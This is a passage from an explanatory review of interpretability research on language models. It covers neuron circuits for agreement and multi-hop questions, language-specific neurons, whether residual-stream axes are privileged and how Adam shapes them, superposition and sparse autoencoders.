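About 200 neurons are enough for near-perfect scores partly because of how the experiment defines success. The logit difference measures only the choice between the singular and plural forms of one verb. Under mean ablation, the other neurons still supply the information that the sentences have in common, including that a verb comes next. The attention heads, which are not included in the count of 200, also work normally throughout. The 200 neurons therefore determine only whether the verb is singular or plural, which is a much smaller task than producing the sentence.

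Within a circuit, neurons at different positions in the sentence do different work. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries", most of the important neurons were in the middle layers and encoded the number of the noun. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17, for example, responds to plural nouns in English and Russian. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers and related to the form of the coming verb.

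Some of these neurons clearly have other jobs too. An activation in Llama can be negative because *b* can be, and positive and negative activations often occur on different inputs. The highest-scoring neuron at "secretaries", number 12,056 in layer 19, contributes to English agreement and takes negative values on plural subjects in English. It also takes positive values, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese forms of the verb "to be able to".

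### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement requires one piece of information about one word. Arora and colleagues also traced a question with an intermediate step, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. To answer "Austin" by reasoning, the model first has to work out that Dallas is in Texas. This time they didn't use a paired sentence. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 neurons that appeared for every dataset. This left 257 neurons.

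From these they picked 23 by hand whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", some factor changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states instead.

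Rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group (number 8,079 in layer 23) by a factor between 0 and 2 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 such questions. It is hard to see why changing one neuron would produce "Texas" if the model had simply memorised a link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The evidence for the groups is weaker. Arora and colleagues selected 23 neurons out of 257 because their descriptions fitted the proposed explanation, and chose the factor for each group after seeing the results. The descriptions are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds mainly to words ending in "un".

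### Ordinary text

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment without using the paired sentences for scoring, and repeated the paired version on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. MLP activations again gave far smaller circuits than MLP outputs. But all the sentences came from the same four templates, and Yao and colleagues' agreement circuit, discussed earlier, failed when an adverb came before the verb. Results like these show that some behaviours run through a few neurons, but not how many behaviours do.

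Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran ten million passages from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts through the model. For each passage, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last token by its gradient and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used an algorithm to divide these linked neurons into groups of at most 128, which they call communities.

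To test the communities, the researchers used another ten million passages and measured how much an ablation changed the model's distribution over next tokens. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They counted a community as explaining part of a prediction if zeroing it changed the distribution substantially (at least 0.7) and zeroing all the other neurons in the same layers barely changed it (at most 0.2). They made an exception for a few neurons that are active on nearly everything. They also required that zeroing those layers entirely change the prediction, because otherwise any group of neurons would pass the second test.

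For 10.3% of the new passages, some community of neurons passed the test in at least one layer, compared with 3% for shuffled groups. When Shilov and colleagues required a single community to account for at least 12 layers, the figure was 3.3%. The true rates could be higher, because the method covers only the last token and each run of the algorithm puts a neuron in just one group even if it works in several. Still, nobody has yet found such a group for about nine out of ten ordinary passages, and in the rest the group accounts for the contribution of only some layers.

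Agreement also seems to be an unusually favourable case. When a language model sorted one set of the communities by function, 42.3% completed common phrases such as "made up". Only 2.9% dealt with grammar, yet these covered 15.3% of the explained passages, so a few grammatical communities are useful in many sentences. The labels are rough, but they suggest that small circuits are easier to find by starting from agreement than from a random sentence.

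Another group of neurons does arithmetic for many tasks. As Shilov and colleagues report, Feucht and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that add numbers in base 10, and the model also uses them for questions about months, weekdays and hours. "Addition" describes their job better than the name of any one of those tasks.

### Six neurons for "an"

Even where a small group of neurons has a clear job, it may be wrong to credit the job to any one member. One of Shilov and colleagues' communities makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but with the community removed it is "crucial". The relevant part of the community is six neurons, each in a different layer. On 8,000 passages that ended in "an", zeroing these six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Zeroing the roughly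 86,000 other neurons in those layers, except for four of the always-active ones, gave only 0.053.

With six neurons there are 64 possible subsets, and Shilov and colleagues tried them all on 100 passages, with the other neurons in those layers still switched off:

| Neurons kept, out of six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except the layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.65 |
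| Only the layer 14 neuron | 0.68 |
| All except the layer 14, layer 5 and layer 12 neurons | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 performs most of the function when the others are removed, but removing it alone makes almost no difference because the others compensate. Shilov and colleagues compare this to redundant voting. Ablating neurons one at a time, as Lakretz and colleagues did with their LSTM, would reveal nothing here.

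Other communities depend on a single member. One community of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in a file called Delta.exe. Removing only neuron 6,134 in layer 23 from this community raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So some neurons in Llama are indispensable to a behaviour on their own and others only as a group, and telling them apart requires testing groups as well as single neurons.

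### A "language network"

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to 18 language models. They gave each model 240 12-word sentences and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, then used a statistical test to rank its units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences. The top 1% of units formed the model's "language network".

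Their units are the coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, which makes 131,072 units. The same coordinate after two successive layers counts as two units, although the two values differ only by what the later layer adds.

In ten of the models, the researchers ablated these units and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units. They give examples from five models, all of which continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" when intact. Four of the five still did after the researchers ablated a random 1% of units. When they ablated the top 1% of language units instead, all five produced nonsense, and Mistral 7B repeated the word "fool". On three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding, ablating as little as 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in performance,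 while ablating the same number of random units had a small effect.

The output clearly depends on these units, but it is less clear that they specialize in language. The random sets match the language units in number but not in the size of their values, and removing unusually large coordinates might disrupt a model whatever they encode. AlKhamissi and colleagues did find that the units respond more to natural language than to equations or C++ code. They also point out that a model without these units can't do any task given in words. By contrast, people with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe.

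The search for reasoning and social units gave weaker results. For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by contrasting hard arithmetic problems with easy ones, and predicted that ablating these units would hurt most on the hardest questions of a mathematics benchmark. Three of ten models clearly showed this pattern. For social inference, they contrasted ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about photographs or maps that had gone out of date. In four of the ten models, ablating the selected units lowered performance on questions about false beliefs more than ablating random units did. Each test used one benchmark and one cut-off, the top 1%, so the other models may have such units that these contrasts did not identify. Alternatively, most models may have no compact set of units for reasoning.

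### The dispute over language-specific neurons

A model that handles both Chinese and French might process them with the same neurons or with different ones. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a way to find MLP neurons that belong to particular languages, called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It starts from how often a neuron is active, meaning above zero, in text from each language. Dividing these frequencies by their sum gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the score is their entropy:

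LAPE = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the activity. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 10% each of Chinese and English tokens. The shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the entropy is 0.74. A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10. A neuron active on 0.6%, 0.1% and 0.1% of tokens would also have an entropy of 0.74, so Tang and colleagues require a minimum level of activity in at least one language. They then select the neurons with the lowest entropy from those that remain, 1% of the total.

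Tang and colleagues set the neurons they had selected for each language to zero in several models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Switching off one language's neurons mostly worsened predictions in that language. They also asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 open questions and had GPT-4 grade its answers from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. With the Chinese neurons off, the model answered one Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

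The neurons were not exclusive to single languages. Scores for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, perhaps because the two languages share characters. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method still counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. Which neurons are selected also depends heavily on the thresholds, according to *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025).

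Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron's preference for a language doesn't make it necessary for that language. Their own method selects neurons by relevance, a score for how much each neuron contributed to the output, which they compute by a backward pass similar to RelP's. For each neuron they collect its relevance over many texts in a language, and choose neurons whose relevance is concentrated in a few extreme values for that language but not for the others. They then zeroed equally many neurons from each method in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and gave it one multiple-choice test in each of three languages. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

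| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English, chosen by LAPE | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| Chinese, chosen by LAPE | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by LAPE | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| English, chosen by relevance | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese, chosen by relevance | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese, chosen by relevance | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
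| Random set, compared with Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

Without the neurons chosen by LAPE, the model's scores hardly changed, and its Vietnamese score even rose, which supports Le and Li's objection. The results for their own neurons are less convincing as evidence of specialisation. Zeroing the "English" neurons lowered the English and Vietnamese scores by about 24% each. Zeroing the "Chinese" neurons lowered the Chinese score less than zeroing a random set did, although Le and Li write that their method beats random selection in every case. Only zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the score for their own language clearly more than the scores for the other languages.

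Le and Li combine damage and selectivity in one number. For Vietnamese, the loss was 14.9 points, and the largest loss in another language was 10.6:

precision = 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58

recall = 14.9 / 37.2 = 0.40

The harmonic mean of the two is 0.47, the highest value in this experiment. A set of neurons that destroyed performance in Vietnamese and left the other languages unaffected would score 1. Each test question has four options, so guessing would get about 25%, and the Vietnamese result had already fallen to that level. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive.

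The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Perplexity depends on predicting every word of a Vietnamese text, while a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter. Neurons that help choose Vietnamese words could therefore affect perplexity a lot and multiple-choice answers very little. This can't be the whole explanation, because Le and Li also graded open answers, and those scores hardly fell without the LAPE neurons either. But the small LLaMA-2 averaged only 1.9 out of 10 in Vietnamese and 2.4 in Chinese to begin with, so its scores couldn't fall much.

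In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) show that neurons chosen by activation alone can be necessary for a language. They tested three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four kinds of text: English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. LAPE counts only how often a neuron's switch is on. Armstrong and colleagues instead averaged the size of the full activation and ranked neurons by the share of it that came from each kind of text. They first excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activation overall, because removing those harms the model on every kind of text. For each kind of text, they then zeroed the top 2% of neurons and compared the result with zeroing a random 2%.

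In Mistral 7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the average prediction error on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than zeroing the random set did, so the probability of the correct next token was typically more than 5,000 times lower. On English, the difference was 0.013 nats, or about 1% in probability. Averaged over the four kinds of text, the damage to the targeted kind was between 1.82 and 3.37 nats in the three models, and the damage to the other kinds was close to zero. Le and Li are right that selective activation doesn't guarantee necessity, but their result for LAPE in one small model doesn't extend to every way of selecting neurons by activation.

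These neurons separate cleanly on four kinds of text, but they can also affect performance on other kinds. When Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the code neurons, accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they zeroed random neurons. In two of the three models, zeroing the English neurons had little effect on the same problems. A label such as "code neuron" depends on which kinds of text the researchers compared, and including mathematics might have produced a different label.

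Armstrong and colleagues applied the same procedure to questions on quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and elementary science, and found no comparable groups. A probe could identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time. But none of the three models' 939,008 neurons drew more than 60% of its activation from a single subject, and zeroing the neurons most selective for a subject did little more damage to that subject than to the others.

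## Do single coordinates of the representation mean anything?

In theory, the native axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, because the matrices around it could absorb any rotation. Elhage and colleagues checked this by rotating a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step they had already changed to treat all directions alike. The test loss was about 3.02 nats, and random rotations changed it less than training from a different random starting point would. The rotated model computes the same function with entirely different coordinates, so if a trained model's native coordinates mean anything, it must be because of how training produced them.

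### What a rotation changes

Imagine a stream with only two coordinates, one for "plural" and one for "past tense", and four forms of the verb "to be". Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives two new axes, A and B:

| Word | Plural | Past | Axis A | Axis B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| are | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| was | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| were | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

All the distances between words are the same in both versions. For example, "is" and "are" are 1 apart, and "are" and "was" are 1.41 apart. But A and B each depend on both number and tense, and A has the same value for "is" and "were", which differ in both. The correlation between "plural" and the best single axis falls from 1 to 0.71.

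A linear probe still works, since adding 0.71 × A to 0.71 × B recovers the plural column exactly. A similarity measure that uses only distances gives the same result for both versions. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a common measure of this kind, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each of two systems and correlates the lists. If one model stored number and tense on separate axes and another stored A and B, RSA would give them a perfect score. Testing whether the axes matter requires a measure that changes when they rotate.

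### Matching axes one by one

De Varda and colleagues applied such a measure to 12 models from six families: GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Pythia and Mamba (which is not a transformer). The largest model has 3 billion parameters. They compared each model's native axes with the axes of another model, the responses of human brains, and linguistic features such as whether a sentence is grammatical.

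The procedure has two steps. For each target unit, they first find the one axis of the model whose values correlate with it most strongly on a training set, ignoring the sign. They then keep that pairing and measure the correlation on held-out data:

score = average over target units *j* of *s*ⱼ × *r*(axis matched to *j*, unit *j*)

Here *r* is the held-out correlation, and *s*ⱼ is +1 or −1 according to the sign of the correlation in training.

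They repeat this after rotating the model's axes at random, and average the score over ten rotations. If the native axes were arbitrary, the score would stay the same. They also use gradient descent, starting from the native axes, to search for the rotation that gives the highest score. If each native axis already lined up with a target, this search would find nothing better.

The comparison between models used 627 English sentences, with Pythia-160M as the reference model. The average score was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with random ones. The difference was small (0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.027) but positive in all 12 pairs. One pair was two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting points. Their native score was higher, at 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs. The shared tuning of the axes therefore doesn't depend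 on a shared architecture.

The brain data came from people who read the same sentences in an fMRI scanner, which records activity in small volumes of tissue called voxels. With native axes, the average correlation with voxels in the language areas was 0.065 in one experiment and 0.071 in the other. Randomly rotating the axes lowered these averages to 0.054 and 0.052, and all 12 models lost some alignment in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because the recordings are noisy. These figures use the most reliable fifth of the voxels, and even those correlated with themselves across sessions at only 0.089 and 0.131.

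The linguistic features covered word endings, grammar and meaning. The "wug" test gives the model made-up words with correct or incorrect endings. BLiMP contains pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The category test contrasts phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" with "caterpillars, and other gems". The last two sets are human ratings, one of how strongly a word relates to senses such as sight and smell, and the other of how pleasant, exciting or controllable its meaning is.

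| Feature set | Native score minus random score | Models with a native advantage | Score with one optimal rotation for all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word endings (wug) | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.679 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.782 |
| Categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.589 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.583 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.598 |

Within BLiMP, the advantage tended to be larger for agreement and irregular forms than for purely structural phenomena.

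### How far from the best axes?

The optimal rotation beat the native axes for every model and every target, usually by far more than the native axes beat random ones. Hence de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". The gap was narrowest for the brain data. Over all the language voxels in the first experiment, the scores were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native ones and 0.057 for optimal ones:

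(0.044 − 0.037) / (0.057 − 0.037) = 0.35

The native axes were about a third of the way from random to optimal, and the second experiment gives the same fraction.

A high optimum is less surprising for linguistic features. When the target is a single feature, the search can point one axis in any direction, which is much like training a linear probe, so any feature that a probe can decode well will have a high optimum. Nor does each feature need its own rotation, and one set of axes can beat the native set everywhere. The scores in the table come from a single rotation fitted to all the feature sets together, and they differ from the separately fitted scores by at most 0.015. But these sets contain only 23 targets, while the models have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The result shows that 23 properties can each have an axis that tracks them fairly well, and a model may encode far more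 properties than it has axes.

According to earlier work by Khosla and colleagues, vision networks and the sensory areas of the brain have native axes much closer to the optimum. Discussing this work, de Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same hidden state to serve many purposes at once, from word endings to reasoning, making it less likely that each axis represents a single property. They leave open whether the difference comes from language itself or from current language models.

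### Reading a feature from a few coordinates

The matching score measures one axis at a time. De Varda and colleagues also asked how many coordinates a probe needs when all of them are available. They trained a linear probe for each feature and used excess kurtosis to measure how unevenly the weights were spread. To compute excess kurtosis, one subtracts the mean from the weights, divides by their standard deviation, averages the fourth powers and subtracts 3. A bell curve gives 0. If 100 weights are split evenly between +1 and −1, the result is −2. If one weight is 1 and the other 99 are 0, it is about 95.

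De Varda and colleagues found that, in every model, the probe's weights were more concentrated in the native basis than under random rotation. They had first put all the coordinates on the same scale, so the result does not simply reflect a few coordinates with large values. They conclude that the model reads each feature from a small subset of units, but they measured how the probe reads features, not how the model's later layers do. They propose that concentrated codes would reduce interference between features, and say they did not test this.

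### The effect grows during training

The advantage of the native axes could come from the architecture or from training. To separate the two, de Varda and colleagues used 29 checkpoints of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they matched two models of the same size that had different random starting points and saw the training data in different orders.

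Before training, the native advantage averaged 0.003, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so any contribution from the architecture alone must be small. When training ended at 143,000 steps, the advantage averaged 0.014 and had grown in all five model sizes. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens.

The same checkpoints show that RSA can miss a drop in similarity between individual coordinates. In the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, RSA between the two copies rose throughout training, but the score for matched axes peaked somewhere between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. The copies' individual coordinates were therefore more alike near the start of training than at the end.

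### Adam and the choice of axes

The leading suspect is Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to adjust a model's weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient and another, *v*, of the squared gradient. The step is

change in weight = −*η* × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*)

where *η* is the learning rate and *ε* is a tiny constant. Dividing by √*v* means that a weight with small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients.

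This makes the path of training depend on the axes. Suppose two weights have gradients of 1 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent moves them in the ratio 10 to 1, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount, along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the verb example, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78), and Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates. Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so only the first weight moves. Gradient descent would take the same step in both coordinate systems.

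Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces the difference to Adam's squaring of each gradient coordinate, which gives different results before and after a rotation unless the rotation only reorders the axes or flips their signs. The matching procedure of de Varda and colleagues is also unaffected by order and sign, so it can detect agreement between two models even if training with Adam placed the same properties on differently numbered axes.

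Singh tested this inside attention heads. A head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so applying the same rotation to both does not change the model's output. Two copies of a model that differed only by such a rotation stayed equivalent under gradient descent, apart from rounding error. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. A version of Adam that used one shared scale for all the weights preserved the symmetry. These experiments did not test the coordinates of the residual stream.

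Elhage and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of each token's coordinates in the residual stream. If every feature lay along a random direction, the coordinates would follow a bell curve and their excess kurtosis would be about 0. It was far higher in the trained model, and fell almost exactly to 0 after a random rotation. They then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the blocks. The extreme values appeared in the blocks' coordinates, in which the weights are stored, and not in the stream. When each read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models learned as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need privileged axes. These results suggested that the optimiser, Adam, causes the extreme values, though Elhage and colleagues drew that conclusion only tentatively.

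In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, whose steps don't depend on how the axes are rotated. The excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its steps in a rotated basis and then rotated them back. This also brought the excess kurtosis close to 0, with no loss of performance. The extreme values therefore seem to depend on the basis in which Adam computes its steps, and not merely on its use of adaptive steps.

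Rotating the parameter space can harm training. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations, though some structured rotations preserved or improved its performance. Whether a rotation does harm may depend on which weights it mixes.

All the stream experiments measure whether a few coordinates are much larger than the rest, whereas De Varda and colleagues measured whether coordinates respond to the same things across models. A coordinate could be very large without encoding anything recognisable, so the evidence that Adam produces oversized coordinates doesn't establish that it produces meaningful ones. De Varda and colleagues suggest a possible link. Adam scales each MLP output weight separately, and these weights determine how much a neuron adds to each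 coordinate. If a few neurons supply most of a coordinate's input, the coordinate may inherit their tuning, and neurons can develop similar tuning in different models because of their nonlinearity. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation, but one could test it by checking whether the best-matched coordinates get most of their input from a few well-matched neurons.

A more direct test would repeat the axis matching on models trained without Adam. One large candidate is Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), its developers trained it with a variant of Muon, which rescales whole matrices rather than single weights. Singh shows that Muon, like gradient descent, respects the symmetry inside attention heads. But developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam, and these are the first vectors to enter the stream, so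 if Kimi K2 turned out to have privileged axes, Adam could still be responsible.

### Do the signs of coordinates carry features?

*Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for native axes. It argues that the sign of each coordinate carries content and its size carries confidence, so one can read features by counting signs, without learning a rotation.

To find the "animal" feature, Nalagatla runs every vocabulary token through the model on its own and picks 50 animal words. For each coordinate, he compares how often it is positive on those words and on the rest of the vocabulary:

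AUC = (1 + |share positive for animals − share positive for the rest|) / 2

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A coordinate that is positive on 80% of animal words and 30% of other tokens has an AUC of 0.75. The feature is the set of coordinates with an AUC of at least 0.75, together with their usual signs. A new token's score is the fraction of those signs it matches.

Across 175 categories and four language models, the best single coordinate had an average AUC between 0.77 and 0.84. Counting signs over the whole set raised this to between 0.975 and 0.993. Nalagatla found that the results for real categories were better than those for random sets of words, untrained models, and shuffled signs. The features are therefore not an accident of choosing the best of thousands of coordinates, and training must have produced them.

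None of these baselines rotates the axes, and the sign-counting results could survive a rotation. The chance that two vectors have the same sign along a random axis depends only on the angle between them:

probability of the same sign = 1 − angle / 180°

Two vectors 60 degrees apart have the same sign on about two thirds of random axes, while vectors at right angles have the same sign on half. That difference is easy to detect over 2,560 coordinates, the number in two of these models. If animal words point in similar directions, counting matching signs can identify them in almost any basis. The same reasoning applies to another of Nalagatla's results, that a model's next-token predictions partly survive when every coordinate is replaced by its sign. If a vector's coordinates follow a bell curve, as they roughly do after a random rotation, the vector of their signs has a cosine similarity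 of about 0.80 with the original.

Nalagatla also argues that learned directions add little. A trained linear probe had an AUC only 0.018 higher than the sign count, and its weights had the same signs as the coordinates' preferences in 99.9% of cases. But a probe will tend to give a positive weight to any coordinate that is higher for animals, even in a rotated basis. A nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one. This suggests the categories are linearly decodable, which is compatible with each one lying along a direction spread over many axes.

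The interventions support the same conclusion. Nalagatla flipped the signs of a category's coordinates while the model ran and measured the logits of words in that category. The logits fell by 5 to 24 points in 18 of 20 tests, whereas flipping the same number of random coordinates lowered them by at most 4.3. The model's output therefore depends on these sign patterns. But flipping a single coordinate or a small group did nothing, and the effect appeared only beyond roughly 200 to 500 coordinates. A property that takes hundreds of coordinates to change is distributed, even if each coordinate has a consistent sign. Nalagatla claims only that the native basis is sufficient for reading features, not that it is the best one. Recomputing the single-coordinate scores after random rotations would show whether the native basis has any advantage.

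### Coordinate-level and rotation-invariant methods

The results of de Varda and colleagues justify looking at single coordinates, because these carry some information that random directions do not. But the advantage is small, so a study of coordinates still needs the random-rotation control. The "language network" experiments compared selected coordinates with other native coordinates, which shows that the selected ones matter more than the rest but not whether a random direction would matter as much. Human readers of BERT's top sentences unsurprisingly found random directions as meaningful as single coordinates, since a difference of 0.02 in correlation would be hard to see by eye.

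A better-than-random correlation also does not make a coordinate the model's "plural" coordinate. De Varda and colleagues did not change any coordinate to see whether the output changed.

Cosine similarity, RSA and other rotation-invariant measures remain sound for comparing the overall geometry of representations, but they cannot support a claim that two models divide the work among their coordinates in the same way. To support that claim, a researcher also needs to report a score that changes under rotation, such as the matched-axis correlation, with both the random baseline and the optimum. The large gap between native and optimal axes supports methods that look for directions across many coordinates.

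## What do directions across many units encode?

De Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation of a model's axes and found one that followed linguistic features much more closely than the native axes did. But no rotation can give every feature its own axis if there are more features than coordinates. Superposition gets around this limit by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference between them.

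### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a model has only two coordinates in which to encode three features: whether a word is plural, whether it is in the past tense and whether it is French. It can spread the three directions evenly around a circle, 120 degrees apart:

plural = (1, 0)

past = (−0.5, 0.87)

French = (−0.5, −0.87)

The overlap of any two is their dot product, cos 120° = −1/2. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If each active feature has a strength of 1, the layer gets these readings:

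| Active features | Vector | Readings for plural, past, French | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Plural and past | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because the nonlinearity removes its negative interference with the other two. When two are active, each loses half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out.

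How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 0.03% of inputs. A model that encoded two of the features at right angles and left out the third would misread the third on 1% of inputs, more than 30 times as often. If each feature is instead active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs, and the average squared error is 0.56 with three directions, compared with 0.5 when one feature is left out. Most properties that a text can have are rare, so this kind of code suits language.

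A real model has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. If one direction lies along the first axis and a second is drawn at random, their overlap is the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/*d* and the overlap is typically about 1/√*d* in size. For the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B, that is 1/64, or 0.016. If 25 other features are active at the same strength, their overlaps partly cancel, leaving a total interference of about √25 × 0.016 = 0.08, which is small compared with a reading of 1. With 1,000 active features, the interference would be about 0.5. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular in this space, but the number that fit with only small overlaps grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

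In such a code, each feature has its own direction, but each coordinate is shared by several features. The first coordinate in the example is 1 for plural words and −0.5 for past-tense or French ones. A researcher who studied it alone would call it polysemantic, and ablating it would damage all three features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

We chose the directions in this example ourselves. In a trained model researchers have to find them, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It computes an activation for each of *m* entries in a dictionary, where *m* is usually much larger than the number of coordinates. It then rebuilds the model's vector *x* from the entries' directions, which are the columns of *W*_dec:

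*f* = max(0, *W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two constant vectors to make this loss small over a large collection of the model's vectors:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, which pushes the SAE to use few entries for each vector. The directions have length one because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest activations.

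The penalty leads the SAE to learn meaningful directions. In the example, an SAE could reconstruct every vector perfectly with four dictionary entries that point along the positive and negative axes. To reconstruct the vector for "past", it would need activations of 0.5 and 0.87, a total of 1.37. With an entry along the "past" direction, it would need an activation of only 1. When most inputs have one active feature, a dictionary with the three original directions therefore has a lower loss.

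If this works on a real model, the dictionary is a list of candidate components, and the activations show which are active on each token but not which ones the output depends on. Solinsky and Pakhomov found with plural nouns that some entries mark a feature without affecting the verb.

### What the dictionary gets wrong

The SAE's loss penalises total activation, so the entries it learns don't always match the directions the model uses. Suppose a model encodes colour and shape along perpendicular directions, so that a red circle is the sum of "red" and "circle", each at strength 1. With one entry for each, the activations add up to 2. But the sum has length 1.41, so a single "red circle" entry needs an activation of only 1.41. Given enough spare entries, the SAE can lower its loss by giving every combination its own entry, and the result will look like Olah's 16-unit local code even though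 the model represents colours and shapes separately.

Researchers call this feature splitting. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every passage in its training data. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested for it with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP block's output from its input. They trained dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 entries on the same small model. The larger dictionaries had more entries in use, but the extra entries were narrower versions of those in the smaller ones.

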